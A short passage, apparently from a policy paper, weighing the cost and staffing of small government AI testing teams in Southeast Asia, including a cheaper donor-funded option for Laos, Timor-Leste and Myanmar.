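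A smaller start would avoid much of this. A team of eight, three of them on international pay, would cost about $930,000 a year, including five computing projects. The team could run local-language tests and a couple of audits while training the next recruits, perhaps with a Singaporean or Japanese tester on loan for the first year. To attract good engineers, the government would need to guarantee the jobs for about five years.

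Laos, Timor-Leste and Myanmar are short of both money and engineers. Even $930,000 a year is a lot for a ministry that still lacks basic digital systems, and it would find very few local engineers to hire. It would be better to start with two or three officials who can run a simple test and know whom to call in Singapore. Donors could easily fund these positions, as long as more than one contributes.
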